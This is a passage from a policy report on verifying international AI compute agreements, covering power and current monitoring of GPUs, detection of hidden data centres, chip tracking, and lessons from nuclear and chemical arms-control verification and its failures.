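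The researchers express this uncertainty as β (beta), the largest hidden computation that a power reading can't exclude, as a share of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. It is the smaller of two limits:

- the energy limit, h × (r₂ − r₁) / r₀ + b
- the capacity limit, 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation, r₀ is the least energy a hidden operation could take, and b is the uncertainty about overhead. The factor of 2 reflects that an A100 can work twice as fast in a simpler format, which is also why β can exceed 1. As h increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls, so the worst case is where they meet, at h = 0.42. The energy limit is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16, and the capacity limit is 2 × 0.58 = 1.16.

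A β of 1.16 means the meter can't rule out a hidden workload larger than the chip's whole declared capacity. This bound is cautious, and real hardware may not be able to reach it. But the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, and in one pair the second job did extra work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

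Additional evidence or assumptions reduce β. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier has besides the meter | β |
|---|---|
| Confirmation of the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| A re-run of the declared work, and a reading of the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Grounds to assume that hidden operations take as much energy as those in a real language model | 0.071 |
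| Grounds to assume that the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

Nobody yet has a deployable way to read the clock speed independently, and without one a re-run leaves β at about 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what a cheat would want to run. The measurements come from single A100s, and the researchers give no formula for a whole data centre. If the 0.059 figure carried over to 20,000 chips, the hidden share would equal about 1,180 of them, which would take two years to complete the 3 × 10²⁵ run.

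### Recognising undeclared work

Total energy doesn't show how a chip's current varies from moment to moment, which differs between kinds of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used this difference to test an idea from Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The verifier first records the current while the chip does its declared work. Software trained on these recordings later flags current that doesn't match them, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

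Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current through a power cable of one Nvidia H200, using a clamp-on probe that took about 200,000 readings a second. The declared activities were generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. Software analyzed the recording in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9% of those that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had tried to hide in five ways. In a continuous test, an alarm went off when three of five consecutive windows were flagged. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

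This success is consistent with the weak result for power meters, because the two studies measure different things. β concerns how much computation ran, judged from total energy alone and allowing for anything the hardware might do. Kimpson's monitor checks whether the pattern of the current matches the declared work, and two jobs that use the same energy can have very different patterns. The 99.9% applies only to the workloads tested and doesn't bound what a prover could hide. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector, and the model had only 168 million weights and ran on one chip.

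The reference recording is the weakest part of the method. If the verifier forgets to record some of the declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which at least reveal the mistake. In one test, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the prover trains a model during the recording, the software may classify training as normal. The monitor then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, so it appears to work perfectly.

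A verifier can test for this by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test exposed one faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of the known training, but another monitor recognised ordinary training and still missed a hidden run. Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to witness the recording of the references and make sure no training takes place during it. The verifier also has to record on several days, because a monitor using references from a single session flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

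### What one false alarm says about 10,000 chips

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 a day.

However, one alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for one event in 8.8 hours is equivalent to about 700 to 150,000 alarms a day across those 10,000 chips. The alarm also came while the chip was idle. Kimpson monitored declared inference for less than half an hour without a false alarm, but a test that short can't exclude a rate of 6.3 an hour per chip, or 1.5 million a day across 10,000 chips.

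An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, not that the prover broke a rule. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran work unrelated to AI, and it couldn't tell that work from training. Inspectors would therefore have to ask the prover to explain each alarm, which they couldn't do thousands of times a day.

One meter for a whole data centre would raise far fewer alarms. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tracked this pattern with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that works even as training speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings,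 with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

That would still mean about three false alarms a day for each building. By combining a full day's readings, the researchers cut the rate to 0.1% per run and still caught at least 87% of runs in which the simulated operator used the most effective disguise they had found. In small training experiments, that disguise raised the computing needed to reach a given result by 93% to 267%. But all the power traces were simulated, and the method detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

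### Ten ways to look for violations

A verifier has to know where the chips are before it can attach a meter to them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods that could detect secret data centres or forbidden training, and groups them by the cooperation they need.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
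| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling equipment, waste heat, construction | Nothing from the other country |
| Whistleblowers | Sites and projects known to insiders | Nothing from the other country |
| Energy monitoring | Large, steady electricity use | Nothing from the other country |
| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips and parts | Nothing from the other country |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Nothing from the other country |
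| Data centre inspections | Chips missing from the declared inventory | Permission to enter |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes | Permission to enter |
| AI developer inspections | Unauthorised code and training | Permission to enter |
| Chip location tracking | Chips that have moved | Rules for chip makers |
| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, reported by the chip itself | Rules for chip makers |

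Most of these methods have precedents outside AI. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks where exported weapons end up, and economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth. The closest precedent for chip-based reporting is a line of Nvidia GPUs whose built-in software could detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

Wasil and colleagues rely on overlapping methods because no single one is foolproof. The five that don't need the suspected country's permission are the easiest to start, but they work best for large facilities and reveal little about what software is running. Inspections can reveal more, but only if that country agrees to them. Rules for chip makers would not affect the millions of chips already in use without the required features.

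### How small a data centre can be and still stand out

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals, including one by Wasil and colleagues, by which of three problems they solve: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, and they found that the proposals give this search less attention than the control of monitored chips.

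Satellites can find a large data centre mainly because of its cooling equipment. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small is unusual. A facility a tenth as powerful can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

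Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection works down to about 10,000 chips, based partly on a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records have similar limits. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which a utility could hardly overlook. A steady 10-megawatt load is also visible, but it could belong to a smelter, a paper mill, a cryptocurrency mine or one of several hundred ordinary data centres. A 100-kilowatt load looks like that of any one of millions of mid-sized businesses.

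Investigators can use sales records to estimate how much computing could be hidden. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It located the data centres that hold 15% of them and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could fill fifty data centres like the one in the earlier example, although nothing suggests that anyone has assembled them in secret.

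These estimates mostly assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues add other sources of evidence, such as records from companies that sell data-centre equipment, social media posts about construction, and checks for hidden rooms in declared buildings. They too expect a well-hidden site with good security to be hard to find.

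### Tracking chips to their address

Tracking new chips should be easier than searching for old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI processors, only three companies make the high-speed memory these processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If every chip were registered this way, a missing one would be evidence of undeclared computing.

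A registry needs a way to confirm that a chip is still at its registered address. One way is to send the chip a message from a server in a known place and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes a millisecond or less, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s.

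On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to check where their chips are, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software combines server data with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the chips in Epoch's count. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date, and that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to confirm that a chip is still near Singapore, but not to identify the building it is in.

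Congress may require such checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers may add to the annual defence bill, would accept facility inspections, company statements or location signals as ways to track a chip. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

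The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and weaken the chips' security. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill doesn't require kill switches. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) objects that the March version calls for only "periodic" audits, which may give an owner time to prepare, and gives the government up to a year to introduce the rules.

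The bill and Nvidia's software both serve American export controls. The software produces evidence for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), so China would learn nothing from it about chips in America. An agreement between rivals would need a registry that both could check, covering Chinese chips as well as Nvidia's. Even then, a chip's location wouldn't show what it was running, and the registry wouldn't reveal chips that had never been entered in it.

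### Whether small hidden sites would matter

How much harm an undetected site could do depends on the limit in the agreement. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a hard cap on training, and their caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, hidden chips would reach the lowest cap, the example's 3 × 10²⁵ and the highest cap in these times:

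| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 24 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 2.4 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 12 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9 days | 10 months |

If training runs were capped at 10²⁷ operations, a violation would take so many chips that satellites and electricity records would have a good chance of exposing it. A cap of 10²⁴ is much harder to police, because 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month, and the building that held them could look like part of a hospital from the air. The proposal with that cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also monitor any cluster of chips with the computing power of 16 or more H100s. Satellites could not find a cluster that small, so the rule would have to rely on chip registries, inspections and insiders.

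Better training methods make small sites more dangerous over time. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the calculations, 1,000 chips could do in 12 weeks what used to take 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also mention training methods that need less communication between chips, which would let scattered sites work together. A hundred containers with 100 chips each could then match a 10,000-chip data centre, and no single site would stand out in satellite images.

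A cap on training also does not cover inference. One eight-GPU server can run a large model, so a container with 100 chips could run a dozen copies. Those copies are unlikely to decide a race against companies with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they would matter more under an agreement that stopped everyone else from using AI to do AI research. A stricter agreement therefore increases the advantage from a small amount of hidden computing, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

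The risk from hidden chips might fall over time. If every new chip were registered, the only hidden chips would be those sold before the agreement began, and these would become outdated. If Petrie and Aarne are right about how quickly that happens, the risk would be greatest in the agreement's first three or four years, unless better methods extended the chips' useful life.

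## How arms-control agreements were verified and how verification failed

Weapons inspectors have to confirm what a country declares and find what it leaves out, and a chip registry would pose the same two problems. Over decades, inspectors have become good at confirming declarations. Most of the serious failures involved something undeclared, or a violation that governments knew about but couldn't reverse.

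For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other from a distance, with satellites, radar and other equipment called national technical means. From the 1980s, they also exchanged data about their forces and sent inspectors to confirm it. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that national technical means still supplied most of the information used to verify later treaties.

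### Checking a ban on missiles

The first treaty with extensive inspections was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors confirmed the lists, watched the weapons being destroyed, and came back at short notice to check that no more had appeared.

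The initial count took 60 days in the summer of 1988. American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to the official history of the US inspection agency. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. A team from each country also measured samples of the other's equipment, so that later inspectors could use standard dimensions to tell banned missiles from legal ones.

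According to the head of the Soviet inspection agency, a team making a short-notice visit landed at an agreed airport and had up to 24 hours to name the site it wanted to see. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, and the inspection could last up to 24 hours. The treaty allowed each side 20 such visits a year at first, falling to 10 a year in the last five years.

By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) on the treaty lists 851 inspections by the United States over 13 years and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date.

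### Watching a factory gate

Production was the hardest part of the ban to check. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another chapter of the official history, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar railcars, inside canisters of similar size and weight. American negotiators worried that an SS-20 might leave in an SS-25 canister.

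Their solution was to let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its exits around the clock. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but never go inside. When a railcar big enough to hold an SS-20 came out, they could weigh and measure it and scan the canister with a radiographic imaging system. The scan had to distinguish the SS-20's second stage, which was 2.87 metres long, from the SS-25's, which was 3.07. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a canister and have it opened.

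In return, Soviet inspectors monitored a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The United States was not building a lookalike missile there, but it accepted the same intrusive monitoring for reciprocity. The arrangement kept secret how the SS-25 was made, because inspectors checked only what left the Soviet factory.

### Counting warheads on missiles

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its predecessor, START I, had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many the missile carried, so the totals could be far too high. In July 2009, START I data listed more than 5,900 American warheads, while the Pentagon's own figure was under 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

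New START checked real numbers, in four steps:

1. Every six months, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, bombers, launchers and bases, including the number of warheads deployed at each missile or submarine base. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number.
2. Between these updates, each side notified the other of changes, such as a missile going into storage.
3. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host told them how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile there. These are the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.
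4. The inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles themselves. The host could cover them, but the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that their number had to remain evident.

Bombers were an exception, because the treaty counted each as one warhead however many it could carry.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at sites with deployed weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If 5% of missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks would have had a 40% chance of including at least one of them, rising to 92% over five years. Satellites and the constant notifications made cheating harder to hide, since a false count had to be consistent with everything else the other side knew.

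By February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

Good instruments can give wrong results when they are badly calibrated, as a dispute over nuclear testing shows. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it until 1990, partly because it suspected that some Soviet tests had been larger. American analysts estimated the size of each explosion from its seismic waves, using a formula derived largely from tests in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of these waves than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same size.

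In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests on site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and electrical pulses showed how fast the cable was shortening. A faster shock wave meant a larger explosion. Both sides also recorded the seismic waves so they could compare the two methods.

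The experiment helped them agree on a new protocol in 1990, which let each side bring equipment to the other's larger tests. It also let the host use a device to interrupt the recording around the moment of detonation, so the visitors could not pick up signals revealing the bomb's design. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last test by the time the protocol took effect that December.

### Accounting for nuclear material and chemicals

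The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material since the last visit. The time between checks matters because the agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, within one month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran.

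The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can conclude either that a country's declared nuclear material is still in peaceful use or that all of its nuclear material is. The broader conclusion also means that the agency has found no sign of anything undeclared. For 2024, the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for only 75 of the 190 states where it worked. All 75 had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency was still assessing whether another 61 states with the protocol had anything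 undeclared.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines disarmament with checks on civilian industry. Members declare their weapons and the factories that made them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch them being destroyed. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. The OPCW also inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses.

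The convention addresses undeclared sites by letting any member demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory. The host may shield equipment and documents unrelated to the complaint. No country has demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because one that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a demand in return.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

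None of these regimes required inspectors to confirm that an object was a genuine nuclear warhead. Future agreements might, for example if countries promised to dismantle warheads and inspectors had to check that the objects being dismantled weren't dummies. Inspectors could check by measuring the radiation from a warhead, but the measurements would also reveal what the warhead is made of and how it is built.

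An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed yes or no. Some barriers test for attributes, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium. Others compare the object's radiation with a template, a secret recording from a warhead that both sides accept as real.

American laboratories built several inspection systems that paired a detector with a computer. CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, used a detector precise enough that its raw readings were highly sensitive information, so its computer had no permanent memory to store them. TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, used a less precise detector and compared each object with a template. The host and the inspector each had reason to distrust the computer in both systems.

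Britain and Norway began working on that mutual distrust in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to seek help in making them, so Britain had a strong reason to keep Norwegian inspectors from learning anything about warhead design. The two countries together designed an information barrier that used simple electronics and showed the result as a red or green light. They swapped roles for a 2009 exercise in Norway, in which Norwegians played the nuclear power, Britons played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt took the place of plutonium.

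Joint design helps each side understand the equipment, but each still has to confirm that the device in the room matches the design.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed to avoid the problem by never recording the secret. In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes detectors behind it. Some parts of a warhead let more neutrons through than others, so the detectors would normally record an image of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the image's negative.

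Suppose every detector should finish with a count of 1,000. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a particular detector, the host loads that detector with a count of 700 beforehand. Every detector then ends at about 1,000 when the warhead is genuine, and the inspector sees a blank image that contains no information about the design. Some detectors end too high or too low if the warhead is a dummy.

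A host might try to load the detectors with the negative of the dummy instead. To counter this, the inspector first obtains a warhead that is very likely to be real, for instance by picking it at random from a deployed missile. After the host has prepared the sets of detectors, the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind that warhead and which goes behind the object under test. A set prepared for the dummy has a 50% chance of ending up behind the real warhead, where it would produce a visible image. After five rounds, the chance of catching the host is about 97%.

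The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so no one has to trust an electronic circuit. In 2016 a group including Glaser and Goldston showed that the principle worked, using patterns of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads.

### Why warhead checks stayed in the laboratory

These methods never became routine mainly because no treaty needed them. The INF Treaty required countries to destroy missiles but let them keep the nuclear material from the warheads. New START capped deployed warheads. A country gained nothing by passing off a dummy as real, because the dummy would count against its limit. Inspectors only needed to make sure that no real warhead was passed off as a non-nuclear object, so the treaty let them use radiation detectors to check objects declared non-nuclear.

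Information barriers came closest to routine use under the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed them for plutonium from dismantled weapons. They produced prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but the two governments never put the system into operation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) reports that the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all failed to negotiate limits on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. It adds that an agreement covering every type of warhead would probably require intrusive checks.

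There is also an unsolved technical problem, since a template is only as good as the evidence that it came from a real warhead.

### Where verification broke down

Verification can fail in four ways, which cover the best-documented cases: instruments may give wrong or inadequate measurements, inspectors may lack access to the evidence, analysts may misinterpret the evidence they have, or governments may know about a violation and fail to enforce the agreement.

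| Kind of failure | Case | What gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | Iraq before 1991 | Access |
| No verification | Soviet biological weapons | Access, then interpretation |
| Incomplete declaration | Syria's chemical weapons | Access, then enforcement |
| Violation detected but not remedied | North Korea; the INF Treaty | Enforcement |
| Inspections suspended | New START | Access |
| False accusation | Iraq in 2003 | Interpretation |

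Faulty instruments caused none of them.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found that none was missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. It was also enriching uranium at undeclared sites with electromagnetic separators, a method that other countries had abandoned as inefficient.

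Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after the country's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers. The IAEA's earlier measurements had been correct, but in practice it looked where governments said their nuclear material was, even though it had a legal right to request special inspections elsewhere.

The IAEA responded by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must describe their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work. But the protocol is voluntary, and 45 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements did not have it in force at the end of 2024.

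### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides for no inspections or inspectorate, so it relies on members to keep their word. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government was suspicious, but some leading Western scientists found the explanation plausible, and the convention gave outsiders no right to inspect the laboratory.

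Insiders finally confirmed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Researchers later mapped the movements of victims of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

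### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. The operation was a success when measured against the declaration.

The declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had not reported any, and Syria repeatedly changed its account when they asked about the results. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible. The samples had shown that Syria had left something out of its declaration, but not where it was, and inspectors depended on the government for access.

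Enforcement then failed too. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, including by vetoing an extension of the investigators' mandate. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Syria still did not submit a full declaration. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

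### North Korea and the end of the INF Treaty

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's chemists could test this because one form of plutonium decays into the element americium. Separation removes the americium, and more then builds up at a known rate, so its quantity shows how long ago the separation happened. The samples indicated at least three separations, and satellite images showed two sites that probably held undeclared waste.

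In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of those sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only urged it to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for eight years but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. The measurement had worked well, but governments had few ways to compel a country that was willing to accept isolation and could threaten Seoul with artillery.

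Enforcement also failed under the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Inspections had ended 13 years earlier, so the evidence came from American intelligence, which was reluctant to publish it. Russia denied the charge. It later showed the missile to journalists and foreign military officers and said its range was 480 kilometres, just below the banned range, but nobody could confirm that figure from a display. Russia also accused the United States of violations, notably deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire banned missiles.

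Five years of talks and sanctions did not bring Russia back into compliance. The United States responded to the violation by withdrawing in August 2019, which freed it from the same limits.

### New START's last years

Under New START, Russia refused to let American inspectors return after a pause. The two countries had agreed to suspend inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. The treaty allowed exemptions, but the United States replied that they were for specific problems at specific sites. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine.

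Russia promised to stay within the limits but stopped sending data. The United States withheld its own data in return and, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), stopped Russian inspections on its territory. These measures were meant to bring Russia back into compliance but failed.

This reduced American knowledge gradually. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but said it might at times have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number. Satellites can spot a major build-up, but they can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The report conceded that even renewed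 inspections would not have removed all uncertainty.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer included no verification, as another Congressional Research Service paper points out, so it was only a pledge. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. President Trump called for a new and better treaty, and his officials wanted it to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China declined to join disarmament talks at that stage. Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

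Negotiations had still not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The public also knows less now, because the State Department's yearly compliance reports ended with New START (NTI, *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*).

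The IAEA has lost access in Iran in a similar way. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 inspectors still could not enter several Iranian nuclear sites that a war had damaged a year earlier. Iran argued that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (quoted in IAEA, 2026). The agency aims to detect missing uranium within a month, but it has little chance of doing so at a site it can't visit for a year.

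### The accusation against Iraq in 2003

In late 2002, Iraq readmitted UN inspectors after a four-year gap. The UN team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left in March 2003, while the IAEA looked for signs of a nuclear programme. Neither found evidence of active programmes to make such weapons, though the UN team found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had some destroyed.

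The American and British governments insisted the weapons existed. American officials said Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, although experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. The IAEA agreed with those experts. On 7 March it also told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

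Inspectors' access to Iraq was imperfect but improving, and their findings were largely right. The failure was in how analysts interpreted the evidence. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and in 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its weapons without witnesses or complete records, so it could not prove they were gone. Analysts took the gaps in its accounts as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Inspectors asked for more time to resolve the remaining questions. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

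## Where the comparison with arms control holds and where it breaks

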